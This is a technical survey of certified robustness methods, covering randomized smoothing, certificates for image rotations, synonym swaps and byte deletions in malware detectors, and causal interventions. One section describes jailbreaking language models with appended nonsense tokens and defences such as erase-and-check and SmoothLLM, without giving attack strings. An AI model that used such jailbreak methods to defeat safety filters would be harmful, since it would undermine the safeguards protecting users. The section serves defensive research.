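Predicting without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the vote was too close to call on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, that fell to 1%. The certificate rules out a wrong label from g, but an attacker could still force abstentions. Although a change shorter than R can't alter the true majority, it may bring the majority so close to half that the system can't settle the vote from a sample and abstains.

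The error rate of 0.001 is the probability, over the random noise, that the procedure returns a radius within which g's answer changes. It applies to each input separately, so a test set of 10,000 images may contain up to 10 false certificates on average. If a certificate is true, no attack within the radius can change g's answer, so the error rate is not the chance that an attack succeeds. Reducing the rate to one in a million lowers the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify only from 1.91 to 1.82.

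### How much noise to add

Doubling σ doubles the radius if the vote shares stay the same, but more noise also hides more of the image, which changes the vote shares. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers that Cohen and colleagues trained classified 67% of images correctly at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0.

Suppose a class occupies a strip of inputs, and x lies in the middle, a distance of 1 from each edge. With 100,000 copies and σ = 0.1, every copy falls inside the strip, and the ceiling limits the radius to 0.38. A typical sample gives a radius of about 0.89 at σ = 0.25, about 0.83 at 0.5, and only 0.46 at 1.0. At 1.5, more than half the copies fall outside the strip, so there is no certificate. Once σ is large enough, a class with a narrow region loses the vote everywhere, and g never returns it, however good the base classifier is. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes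 this as a vanishing decision region. The best σ therefore depends on the input and on the radius one wants.

Smoothing with normal noise is poorly suited to ℓ∞ bounds in high dimensions. For an input with n values, an ℓ2 guarantee converts to an ℓ∞ guarantee smaller by a factor of √n, so the ℓ2 ceiling of 1.91 covers 8.8/255 for a CIFAR-10 photograph but only 1.3/255 for an ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. The usual ImageNet bound of 4/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. A better proof can't close the gap, because the changes that can be certified from the vote shares alone form exactly an ℓ2 ball.

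Cohen and colleagues' partial answer is that larger images tolerate more noise. If an image grows from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels, each old pixel becomes a block of 16. Averaging over the block divides the noise by 4, so σ can be four times as large. The radius then grows by the same factor as √n, so the ℓ∞ bound it covers stays the same. This works only if the label doesn't depend on the finer detail. In practice, though, researchers use about the same noise levels, from 0.25 to 1, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

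### Certifying an existing model with a denoiser

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but it is of little use for one that can't classify noisy images accurately. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report that on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, smoothing certified 41.4% of images at radius 0.5 when the network was trained on noisy images and 0.8% when it wasn't. Retraining takes a lot of compute, and someone who can only query a finished model can't do it.

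To get round this, Salman and colleagues in 2020 put a denoiser in front of the classifier to clean each noisy copy before it is classified. The theorem holds for any f, so the denoiser and classifier together can serve as the base classifier. Carlini and colleagues later used diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps, as the denoiser, and needed only one step for each copy. The certificate covers the majority vote of the whole pipeline, not the existing classifier on its own.

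*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) retested this design on ImageNet with a 552-million-parameter denoiser, a 305-million-parameter classifier and 10,000 copies per image. The table compares its certified accuracy with the original results of Cohen and colleagues.

| ℓ2 radius | Noise-trained network (2019), best σ | Denoiser and classifier, σ = 0.5 | Denoiser and classifier, σ = 1.0 |
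|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 64.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 52.4% | 37.4% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 0% | 24.0% |

The zero is due to the ceiling, which is 1.60 for 10,000 copies. The 2019 paper probably also contains an error, since it gives σ = 0.5 for the 19% at radius 2. That radius is above the ceiling for σ = 0.5 with 100,000 copies, so the figure presumably belongs to σ = 1.0.

At radius 1, the pipeline's 52.4% is more than twice the 22.4% that LipNeXt certifies with a deterministic proof and a single run. However, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reports 51.6% at radius 0.5 for a pipeline with the same description, σ and number of copies, almost 13 points below the first pipeline's result at that radius. The two papers may have used different test images or implementation details, so small differences between published figures deserve little weight.

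### Why the average radius misleads

Many papers summarize a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius (ACR), which is the mean radius over the test set, counting the radius as zero for every image that g misclassifies or abstains on. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao et al., 2024) proves that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large ACR.

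A classifier that labels every image "cat" shows why. On CIFAR-10 it is right on one image in ten, and noise never changes its answer. With 100,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.5, each cat gets the maximum radius of 1.91, for an ACR of 0.19. Raising σ to 10 multiplies the ACR by 20, to 3.8, and increasing σ further raises it without limit. *Position*, a critique of certified defences by Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), describes a similar classifier, which gives one class 75% of the votes everywhere and so certifies every input despite its low accuracy.

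The measure also gives far more weight to easy images than to hard ones, because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply near 1. At σ = 0.5, raising p_A from 0.990 to 0.999 adds 0.38 to an image's radius, while raising it from 0.550 to 0.559 adds 0.011. Raising an image from just under half the votes to 51% gives it a certificate it previously lacked, but adds only 0.013.

The number of copies also affects comparisons between models. Going from 10,000 copies to 100,000 raises the radius of a unanimous image by 0.31, but raises the radius of an image whose top class gets 60% of the votes by only about 0.01. A model with many unanimous images can therefore move ahead of another model just because more copies were used.

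These weaknesses have affected research. Sun, Mao and colleagues found that existing training methods raised ACR while consistently making models less robust on hard images. They then achieved the best reported ACR on CIFAR-10 by optimizing for easy images, weighting training images by their approximate radius, and discarding hard ones.

They recommend reporting the distribution of p_A over the test set instead. A reader who knows σ can use this distribution to calculate the certified accuracy for any radius and number of copies. Certified accuracy at a stated radius remains a sound measure. ACR is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so it doesn't show whether a model certifies many images at a small radius or a few at a very large one.

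### Noise that depends on the input

The best σ differs between images, but choosing it separately for each can invalidate the certificate. The proof compares the votes at x and at x + δ under the same noise, so the radius computed at x no longer applies if the system would choose a different σ at x + δ. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) constructs a case in which such a method returns an invalid radius. One repair is to store a ball around every image already tested and keep σ fixed inside it, but then the result for one image depends on which images were tested before it.

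*Dual Randomized Smoothing* also certifies the choice of the noise level σ. One smoothed classifier chooses a noise level for the image, such as 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0, in the same way as an ordinary classifier chooses a label. Its certificate gives a radius within which that choice stays the same. A second smoothed classifier then uses the chosen noise level to label the image and gives a radius for the label. The final radius is the smaller of the two. If the noise level is certified to stay the same up to 0.8 and the label up to 1.1, the prediction is certified up to 0.8.

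This keeps the full original guarantee that, for each input, the prediction stays the same under every change within the final radius, with the stated confidence. The two stages' error rates add up, so each stage uses a rate of 0.0005 to keep the total at 0.001. However, either stage can limit the radius, and computation increases by about 60%, from 14.1 to 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image.

After extra training of the classifier, the dual system certified 60.6% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0. Multiscale, the best earlier method with input-dependent noise, certified 55.8%, 41.0% and 25.2%. At each of these radii, one of the two fixed noise levels in the table above did better than the dual system, even without the extra training. The dual system gives reasonable results at both small and large radii, which is useful if the radius that matters isn't known in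 advance. If it is known, the user can choose the best fixed σ for that radius.

### Replacing the noisy runs with a formula

Lin and colleagues try to avoid most of this computation. Their method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, runs the network once on the original image and computes how the network's internal features respond to small changes. Treating that response as linear, it predicts how noise would spread the class scores. It then approximates the resulting class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. It takes the 100,000 draws from this distribution, which requires almost no computation, and uses the share of draws in which A has the highest probability in place of p_A. On CIFAR-10, certification took 0.7 seconds per image instead of 9.8. For one network on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, it took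 1.4 seconds instead of 691.

The method keeps the formula for the radius and the Clopper–Pearson interval, but the interval now covers only the sampling error in the draws from the Dirichlet distribution, not the error from treating the network as linear or from the Dirichlet approximation. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet approximation error shrinks as the spread of the scores shrinks, but their bound contains an unspecified constant, and the procedure doesn't reduce p_A to account for either error. The linear approximation is meant for small changes, whereas a noise vector at σ = 0.5 has a length of about 28 on CIFAR-10.

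Lin and colleagues' own results suggest that the errors are large. For networks trained without noise, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing reports a certified accuracy of 81.1% at radius 0.5, and direct sampling finds 0.8%. A radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.5 requires A to win at least 84% of the votes. With 100,000 copies, direct sampling measures that share to within about half a percentage point, so sampling error can't explain the difference. Most of the radii must therefore be invalid for the smoothed classifier that Cohen and colleagues defined. The difference is better evidence that the approximation fails than that certified robustness has improved, which is how Lin and colleagues present it.

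An earlier shortcut trains a second model to predict the votes and has a milder form of the same problem. In *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024), the predicted radius was larger than the sampled one on 19% to 23% of test images, by about 27% to 37% on average. Some of those larger radii may be correct, since the sampled radius is only a lower bound, but they are unproven.

### Guarantees that hold on average

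The method in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* explicitly gives up certainty about each input but controls how often it is wrong. It replaces the certificate with a proxy, a test that takes little compute and approves an input if the model's confidence on a single noisy copy is above a threshold. To set the threshold, the tester collects 200 to 500 unlabelled images like those the system will receive and runs ordinary smoothing on each. The tester then chooses the lowest threshold at which the proxy seldom approves an image that smoothing could not certify.

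Over future inputs, the probability that an attacker has changed the prediction and the proxy still approves it is at most 5%. This guarantee covers the worst change within the radius for every image, but it is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over images and over the choice of calibration set, not for any particular image or class. The 5% is a share of all inputs, so if the proxy approves 56% of them, up to 9% of its approvals could be false.

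To allow for attacks, the calibration uses the same half-space formula as the original proof. A rate of 5% on attacked images requires a rate of Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ) on clean ones. At σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% for a radius of 0.14, 0.4% for 0.5 and 0.08% for 0.75. Because 500 calibration images are too few to establish a rate below about 0.2%, no threshold qualifies at 0.75, and the paper reports no result for the basic version at that radius. A calibration that takes more computation, using thousands of noisy copies of each image, reaches 0.75.

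With a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, the proxy's certified accuracy was 48.5% at radius 0.14, compared with 56.1% for ordinary smoothing. At radius 0.5 it was 28.0%, compared with 47.6%. The number of runs per image fell from 2,000 to 51, with 50 used to find the majority label and one to approve it. The proxy can also be used as a first filter, with ordinary smoothing applied to the images it rejects. At radius 0.14, this combination approved 72.4% of images, slightly more than the 70.1% that smoothing alone certified, and used an average of 829 runs per image. The proxy's approvals still have only the marginal guarantee.

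The calibration images must come from the same distribution as the clean versions of future inputs. An attacker may alter each image within the radius but must not influence which images arrive. An attacker who keeps submitting images from a rare class on which the proxy is unreliable could get false approvals far more than 5% of the time. The proposed uses, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs should get the full certificate, can tolerate a few errors.

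## Certificates for image transformations and text edits

Rotating a scan by two degrees or shifting it by one pixel hardly changes what a radiologist sees, but either can be a large change in any ℓp distance. In a 224 × 224 image, a two-degree rotation moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by about 3.5 pixels, so a pixel near a sharp edge can go from black to white. An ℓ∞ ball large enough to include that change contains every possible image, even though the rotation is fully described by one number, its angle.

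For changes like this, researchers define the perturbation set by the parameters of a known transformation:

S(x) = { φ(x, α) : α in A }

Here φ(x, α) is the image x after a transformation with parameter α, and A is the allowed range, such as −2° to 2°. For rotation, the set is a curve through the space of images.

Some sets of transformations are small enough to check completely. Shifts of up to four whole pixels in each direction produce 81 images, and running the network on all of them shows whether any shift changes the prediction. Rotation angles are continuous, so even if every tenth of a degree is tested, a certificate must also cover the angles in between.

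### Bounding every pixel over a range of angles

After a rotation, most pixels take their value from a point between four original pixels. Software usually fills in a weighted average of the four, which is called bilinear interpolation. As the angle grows, each pixel's value therefore follows a curve with bends in it.

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, enclose each of these curves between two straight lines. Their method, DeepG, takes three steps. Their example is one pixel of a handwritten digit that turns by up to 45 degrees, or 0.785 radians:

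1. Compute the pixel's value at a few angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians it is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The closest line that stays at or below all five points is 1.07 − 0.90φ, where φ is the angle.
2. Bound how far this line rises above the true curve between the sampled angles. Within a short interval, the excess is at most its value at the midpoint plus half the interval's width times the steepest possible slope. Splitting the worst intervals tightens the bound, which comes to 0.10 here.
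3. Lower the line by that amount. The result, 0.97 − 0.90φ, is below the curve at every angle in the range.

The upper line works the same way. A verifier based on linear bounds then carries the lines for all the pixels through the network. An earlier method kept only the lowest and highest value of each pixel, as if each pixel could rotate by a different angle. For MNIST digits rotated by up to 30 degrees in either direction, the earlier method certified 7.1% of the correctly classified images, and DeepG certified 87.8%.

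The lines still admit some images that no rotation produces, so the network must also withstand a little pixel noise. Training against pixel attacks helps with this. For shifts of up to two pixels, DeepG certified 46.5% of images on a network trained on shifted digits, and 77.0% when the training also included PGD attacks on the pixels.

Cutting the range of angles into short pieces and verifying each one separately also reduces the slack. Splitting 60 degrees into one-degree pieces produces only 60 cases, whereas splitting the range of every pixel in a photograph is impractical. Having so few parameters to split is a large advantage. It partly counters the claim in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) that geometric robustness is intrinsically much harder to verify than ℓp robustness because pixels respond so nonlinearly to the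 angle. That claim holds for a single wide range.

The current version of DeepG, Super-DeepG, exploits this advantage. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, describe it in *Certified geometric robustness*. They want to verify networks that find the runway as an aircraft lands. They noticed that the best line in the first step must touch at least one sampled point, because otherwise the line could be raised. Super-DeepG tries each point with a simple formula and handles all the pixels at once on a graphics processor. With one-degree pieces, it certified 98 of 100 MNIST digits against rotations of up to 30 degrees, which were all the digits that the network classified correctly. With six-degree pieces, it certified 86.

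Super-DeepG took 0.40 seconds per digit and DeepG took 211 seconds, partly because DeepG can't use a graphics processor. FGV, a rival method that relies on intervals and extremely small pieces, takes 0.002 seconds per digit on networks trained to suit it. On a CIFAR-10 network without such training, FGV never certified more than 23% of images, however small the pieces, while Super-DeepG certified 65%.

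### Smoothing over a transformation

*TSS*, the 2021 paper by Li and colleagues, extends randomized smoothing to transformations. To certify a model against changes in brightness, the method adds a random shift to the brightness of the whole image, classifies the result, and repeats this to take a majority vote. Two successive shifts equal one shift by their sum, so shifting the input by b only moves the centre of the random shifts by b. The argument for pixel noise then applies in one dimension, and the prediction holds for every shift smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), where σ is now the standard deviation of the random shifts.

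With σ = 0.3 and p_A = 0.99, this covers shifts of up to 0.70 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. On an ImageNet photograph, a shift of 0.70 has an ℓ2 size of about 270, while certificates from pixel noise rarely reach beyond 2 or 3. However, the sum rule assumes that no value is cut off at 0 or 1 between the two shifts, so it fails when a scanner saturates to pure white.

Other transformations suit other kinds of noise. Gaussian blurs add when measured by squared radius, which can't be negative, so the random blur doesn't need to be symmetric around zero. At p_A = 0.99, the certificate covers blur of up to 3.9 standard deviations with exponential noise, compared with 2.3 with normal noise.

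Rotation has no exact sum rule. Turning an image by 15 degrees twice requires two rounds of interpolation, and the result differs slightly from a single turn of 30 degrees. Because of this interpolation error, the vote on a turned image is not simply a shifted version of the vote on the original. *TSS* therefore certifies rotation with noise on the pixels, not on the angle:

1. Choose closely spaced angles across the range. One setting for CIFAR-10 uses 556.
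2. Rotate the image to each angle and use ordinary smoothing to certify an ℓ2 radius around it. Let R be the smallest of these radii.
3. Compute an upper bound M on the distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest one chosen. This takes a second, finer set of angles and a limit on how fast the image can change between them.
4. If the label is the same at every chosen angle and M is below R, every image on the curve lies inside a certified ball, so the label holds for the whole range.

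One photograph could need over five million runs of the network, with 10,000 noisy copies at each of 556 angles. Li and colleagues avoid most of these runs by stopping at each angle as soon as the radius is sure to exceed M, and by giving up on the image at the first angle that fails.

The table gives certified accuracy against every rotation in the stated range. The DeepG figure combines its 87.8% success rate with the network's 71.2% accuracy on unchanged images.

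| Method | Images | Range | Certified accuracy | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 62.5% | proof |
| Super-DeepG | CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 65% | proof |
| TSS | CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 70.6% | 99.9% confidence |
| TSS | CIFAR-10 | ±30° | 63.6% | 99.9% confidence |
| Super-DeepG | Tiny-ImageNet | ±5° | 18% | proof |
| TSS | ImageNet | ±30° | 30.4% | 99.9% confidence |

The three results at ±10° are too close to rank. DeepG and Super-DeepG were each evaluated on about 100 images, so their results have a standard error of about five points, and the networks differ. *TSS* also blacks out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, which removes about a fifth of the image's area, before classifying it.

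Smoothing a classifier to certify it can also make it less accurate under attack. Under the strongest attacks that Li and colleagues tried, an ordinary ImageNet network kept 49.8% accuracy against changes of scale of up to 30%, while the smoothed classifier kept 36.4% and had a certified accuracy of 26.4%. Against rotations of up to 30 degrees, the two were nearly equal, at 37.0% for the ordinary network and 37.8% for the smoothed one. Smoothing helped against brightness changes of up to 40%, where the ordinary network fell to 18.4% and the smoothed one kept 70.4%, with a certified accuracy of 70.0%.

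### Swapping words for synonyms

Two sequences of words have no natural ℓ2 distance between them, so certificates for text need a different set of allowed changes. The simplest set lets each word change to any word on a fixed list of its synonyms. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) credits this restriction to Jia and colleagues and to Ye and colleagues. It also explains that limiting only the number of changed words is not enough, because "He hates cat" is one word away from "He likes cat". A sentiment classifier with a certificate for any one-word change must give both sentences the same label, so it must be wrong about one of them.

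Suppose a model adds up a weight for each word of a radiology report and flags a fracture if the total is above 0.5. The report reads "small fracture seen". The table lists the allowed words and their weights.

| Original word | Allowed substitutes | Lowest weight |
|---|---|---|
| small (0.2) | tiny (0.1), minor (−0.1) | −0.1 |
| fracture (1.5) | break (0.9) | 0.9 |
| seen (0.1) | noted (0.0) | 0.0 |

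The lowest weights add up to 0.8, which is still above 0.5, so one sum certifies all 12 versions of the report. A neural network takes in each word as a list of numbers. Interval propagation can start from a box that contains the numbers for a word and all its synonyms. Most points in the box correspond to no word, which loosens the bound.

Smoothing also works for synonym substitutions. It makes random copies of the text by replacing every word with a random choice from that word's synonym list, then takes a majority vote over the classifier's predictions. If two words have identical lists, swapping one for the other doesn't change the distribution of the copies, so the vote stays the same. Real lists only partly overlap, so the certificate must allow for the copies that differ.

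*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of smoothing to large language models. The researchers argue that earlier methods need many runs and give loose bounds because some random copies differ in meaning from the original. Their method groups the copies by meaning and drops the outliers before the vote, and they report larger certified bounds with less computation. The proof must account for this filtering carefully, because dropping copies changes the distribution that the votes come from.

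### Random deletion

Synonym lists don't cover insertions or deletions. These matter a great deal for malware detectors, some of which read a program file as a sequence of bytes. An attacker can add bytes anywhere, and a single insertion near the start shifts every later byte. Edit distance handles this because it counts the insertion as one edit.

Huang and colleagues obtain a certificate for edit distance by deleting elements at random. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of x, deletes each element of each copy with probability p, and takes a majority vote.

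Suppose an attacker replaces r elements of x to produce x′. Imagine making the random copies in pairs, one from x and one from x′, with deletions at the same positions. If the deletions happen to remove all r altered elements, the two copies in a pair are identical and get the same vote. This happens with probability p^r. In the worst case, every other pair turns a right vote into a wrong one. If the right class has a share μ of the votes at x, its share at x′ is therefore at least

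μ − (1 − p^r).

With two classes, setting this equal to 1/2 and solving for r gives the certified radius, rounded down to a whole number:

r = log(3/2 − μ) / log p

Insertions and deletions need a different pairing, since x and x′ may have different lengths. Huang and colleagues match the longest sequence of elements that appears in both in the same order. Once deletion removes everything else, the copies are again identical. They prove that the same radius holds for any mixture of the three kinds of edit, even though the smoothing only deletes elements. They found the Neyman–Pearson bound used for normal noise intractable for edit distance, so their bound is looser and the classifier may be robust beyond the certified radius.

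Because μ is at most 1, the radius is at most log(1/2)/log p. The table compares this upper bound with the paper's results on one of its two collections of Windows programs. The last column is for a 250,000-byte file.

| Deletion rate | Accuracy on unchanged files | Highest possible radius | Median certified radius | Bytes left on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.9% | – | – | 250,000 |
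| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 | 25,000 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 | 2,500 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 138 | 137 | 1,250 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 692 | 688 | 250 |

The median radius is at or just below the ceiling at every rate, so the deletion rate almost entirely determines the radius on these files. Even with 99.5% of each program deleted, the detector's certified accuracy was 91% at a radius of 128 bytes, using on the order of 1,000 model runs per file. The second collection was harder, and deleting 99% of each file lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

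A radius of 128 bytes is tiny compared with the file, but it isn't trivial. Huang and colleagues tested detection rules that analysts use and found that 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could avoid most of those rules with fewer edits than the certificate covers. They also lowered the share of votes needed to classify a file as malicious, since attackers seldom want a harmless program flagged. This raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes, with no loss of accuracy.

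Short texts have fewer words to spare. Certifying three edits requires a deletion rate of about 80%, which leaves about four words of a 20-word sentence. *CERT-ED* (2024) adapts random deletion to text and to more than two classes. *AdaptDel* (2025) varies the deletion rate, so a long article can lose a larger share of its words than a short message. The proof must then account for edits that change the rate, as with noise that depends on the input.

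### What counts as one edit

An edit radius means little unless the reader knows whether it counts words or characters. Deleting "no" from "no fracture" reverses the finding. This is one word edit but three character edits, because the space is deleted too. If a classifier of radiology reports is certified for one word edit around "no fracture", it must give "fracture" the same label, so one of the two labels is wrong. A certificate for one character edit excludes this change and covers ordinary typing errors. It also covers the change from "5 mg" to "50 mg", so a smaller unit reduces the problem but does not remove it.

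*CERT-ED* counts edits in tokens, the fragments that a language model's software splits text into. A common word is usually one token, while a rare drug name may be several. The same radius can therefore cover different changes for two models that split text differently. Huang and colleagues point out that their method can count edits in whole machine instructions instead of bytes. Rewriting every byte of one instruction then counts as only one edit.

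Edit distance cannot account for paraphrase, whichever unit it counts. "There is no evidence of fracture" and "The bone is intact" are six word edits apart, although they report the same finding. Deleting "no" from the first sentence takes only one edit but reverses its meaning. Researchers have not agreed on a distance for paraphrase, and one that always followed meaning would have the same difficulty that Tramèr and colleagues described for images.

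One way around this is to seek a weaker guarantee than a worst-case one. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) studies random changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning. These changes shift the average output of a model's internal parts in a consistent direction. Subtracting the shift recovers much of the lost accuracy without retraining, and increases the share of examples with a certificate, which here measures the distance to the point where the answer changes. The guarantees over a population of prompts cover only random rewordings, so they don't protect against someone who searches for the most damaging one.

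### Certificates for prompts

Attackers can often get a language model to answer a harmful request by adding apparently meaningless tokens. These additions may be longer than the request, so threat models limited to small or unnoticeable changes don't cover them. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed a defence called erase-and-check, which uses a separate filter to label text as harmful or safe.

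Suppose the attacker may add up to 20 tokens at the end. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the whole prompt, on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these 21 versions. One of them is the original request, so if the filter flags that, no addition of up to 20 tokens can prevent the rejection. Certified accuracy therefore equals the filter's accuracy on harmful requests with nothing added. This was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller text classifier. DistilBERT's training data included requests from the same collection as the test requests, so it may well do worse on other kinds of requests.

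The computation required depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The figures below are for a prompt of 40 tokens, of which the attacker may have added up to 20.

| Where the added tokens may be | Texts to check |
|---|---|
| at the end | 21 |
| in one block anywhere | 611 |
| scattered anywhere | about 619 billion |

Kumar and colleagues also describe faster versions that check only some of the texts, but these give up the certificate.

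The guarantee covers only harmful prompts being mistaken for safe ones, not the reverse. A filter that flagged every prompt would have a certified accuracy of 100%, so certified accuracy needs to be read together with the accuracy on safe prompts, which was 97% with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. The certificate also doesn't cover harmful requests that the filter misses in their original wording, and an attacker can choose one of those. However, the filter can be used with a language model of any size, because the proof doesn't involve that model.

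SmoothLLM works on the language model directly. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the responses. If each copy has an 80% chance of defeating the attack, the chance that at least half of ten copies defeat it is 99.4%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states the result formally, assuming that the text an attacker adds to the prompt is "k-unstable", which means that it stops working once k of its characters change. An attacker can look for an addition that violates this assumption. The calculation is useful, but it doesn't cover every addition of a given length, as a certificate would have to.

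*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) assumes that only the user's query in an application's prompt can change, while the developer's instructions and the formatting around them stay fixed. The method therefore removes random parts of the query alone. This keeps the application working on every randomly altered copy of the prompt, but the threat set no longer includes attacks that arrive through other parts of the prompt.

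*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Zhenpeng Li, 2026) gives detailed results for LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, language models with about 8 billion parameters each. The models classify network traffic from a written list of its measurements. The perturbation set is an ℓ2 ball over the 14 to 27 measurements that an attacker can control, such as packet sizes. The perturbations change these values before the software writes them into the prompt, rather than editing the text itself. The measurements play the same role as the angle of a rotated image.

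On two of three datasets, certificates for models trained on noisy measurements covered 55% to 100% of samples at a radius large enough to include every change of up to 5% of each measurement's range. Without that training, certified accuracy was between 14% and 57%. On the third dataset, even the standard amount of noise training wasn't enough. Computation was also a limit, and Li used 200 noisy copies instead of the usual 100,000. At σ = 0.25, a unanimous vote of 200 copies can certify a radius of at most 0.456. The median certified radius was about 0.45, so the number of copies limited the radius for a typical sample.

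### Open-ended answers

All of these certificates for prompts concern a choice from a short list, such as harmful or safe. A free-text answer can be right in many wordings, so requiring it to stay the same word for word would count a harmless rephrasing as a failure. A weaker condition uses a judge J, a function that maps an answer to a verdict, and requires only that the verdict stay the same. The language model and the judge together form a classifier, so certificates for classifiers apply to the pair.

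These certificates apply to the verdict of a judge, a function that decides whether a response counts as a successful attack. SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on one. If the judge passes responses that give dangerous instructions in an unusual style, a certificate for "safe" can hold over the entire perturbation set even though the response is harmful for every perturbation. A more accurate judge makes this less common, but the proof can't be used to identify these errors.

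*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) claims the first certified guarantees for generated language, including an AI agent's calls to software tools. Its perturbation set consists of changes to the training data, so its guarantees don't cover changes to the prompt. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* leaves long answers to future work.

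## How causal interventions are chosen as perturbations

A causal intervention changes a cause in the process that produced the input, rather than editing the input directly as a rotation or a swapped synonym does. The tester uses a causal graph to work out how the input changes as a result.

### A causal model of one patient

Suppose a classifier predicts whether a patient has a certain disease from their age, their blood pressure and whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. An invented causal graph for these patients might be:

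```
age ─────────────► disease
 │                    ▲
 ▼                    │
blood pressure ───────┘
 │
 ▼
test ordered ◄──── hospital
```

The arrows into a variable come from its parents, and its descendants are all the variables it affects, directly or through others. The graph doesn't say how large the effects are. Structural equations do:

- Blood pressure = 90 + 0.6 × age + U_B.
- The patient has the disease if age + blood pressure + U_D is above 200.
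- The doctor orders the test if blood pressure + 20 × hospital + U_T is above 140.

The hospital is 0 or 1, and hospital 1 tests more readily. Each U is an unobserved input that stands for everything else affecting its variable, such as diet for blood pressure.

If a patient aged 50 at hospital 0 has a blood pressure of 125, U_B must be 5, because 90 + 30 + 5 = 125. We also assume that U_D is 0 and U_T is 5. We can then compute a counterfactual, which describes what this patient would be like at 70, by keeping the three unobserved inputs fixed, setting age to 70 and recomputing everything downstream.

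| | Original | Age changed in isolation | Age changed by intervention | Hospital changed by intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 50 | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| Blood pressure | 125 | 125 | 137 | 125 |
| Test ordered | no | no | yes | yes |
| Age + blood pressure | 175 | 195 | 207 | 175 |
| Disease | no | no | yes | no |

A norm ball includes the isolated change and assigns it the original label. But a 70-year-old with a blood pressure of 125 has a U_B of −7, so the isolated change describes a different person, whose blood pressure is unusually low for their age. The original patient has the disease at 70, so a classifier that still predicted "no disease" would be wrong. Moving the patient to the other hospital changes only the test, so the prediction should stay the same.

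### Kinds of intervention

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf, 2021) describes two kinds of intervention on an individual. One is a hard intervention, which fixes a variable and removes every arrow into it in the causal graph. If a drug held the patient's blood pressure at 120, written do(blood pressure = 120), then the sum at 70 would be 120 + 70 = 190, and the patient would not have the disease.

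An additive intervention shifts a variable by some amount Δ and keeps the arrows:

X_i = f_i(parents of X_i, U_i) + Δ_i

A salty diet might add 8 to the patient's blood pressure, which would still rise by 0.6 for each year of age. The tester can limit the size of this added amount, Δ, just as ε limits the size of a change to an image.

*Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions* (Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska, 2021) defines two more kinds of intervention for variables with a limited number of values. In its models, each variable has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. A parametric intervention replaces some of these probabilities. For example, a hospital that tested 73% of sick patients might now test only 50%. Fixing a variable is a special case in which one value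 gets a probability of 1.

A structural intervention changes a variable's parents and gives it a new table to match. If the hospital decides to test everyone over 60, age becomes a parent of test ordering. Wang and colleagues allow any such change that doesn't create a loop in the graph.

Changing a probability table changes how often events occur in a population. The perturbation set then contains populations with different distributions of patients, instead of altered versions of one patient. A classifier's robustness becomes its performance on the population where it does worst.

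### Choosing the intervention set

The intervention set contains every intervention that the tester considers plausible. The tester first decides which mechanisms could change once the model is in use, and usually assumes that the rest stay the same. This assumption relies on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that mechanisms do not influence one another, so changing some tends to leave the others unchanged. For instance, a new testing policy does not alter how blood pressure rises with age.

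The principle doesn't specify which mechanisms will change, and a tester can easily overlook one. In an example from *Counterfactual Normalization* (2018), patients who take beta blockers and don't have meningitis may rarely visit a hospital if a local clinic manages their chronic condition. Beta blockers will then appear associated with meningitis in the hospital's records. If the clinic closed, that association would weaken, though nothing about either illness had changed. A tester who considered only biology and hospital policy would miss the clinic's effect.

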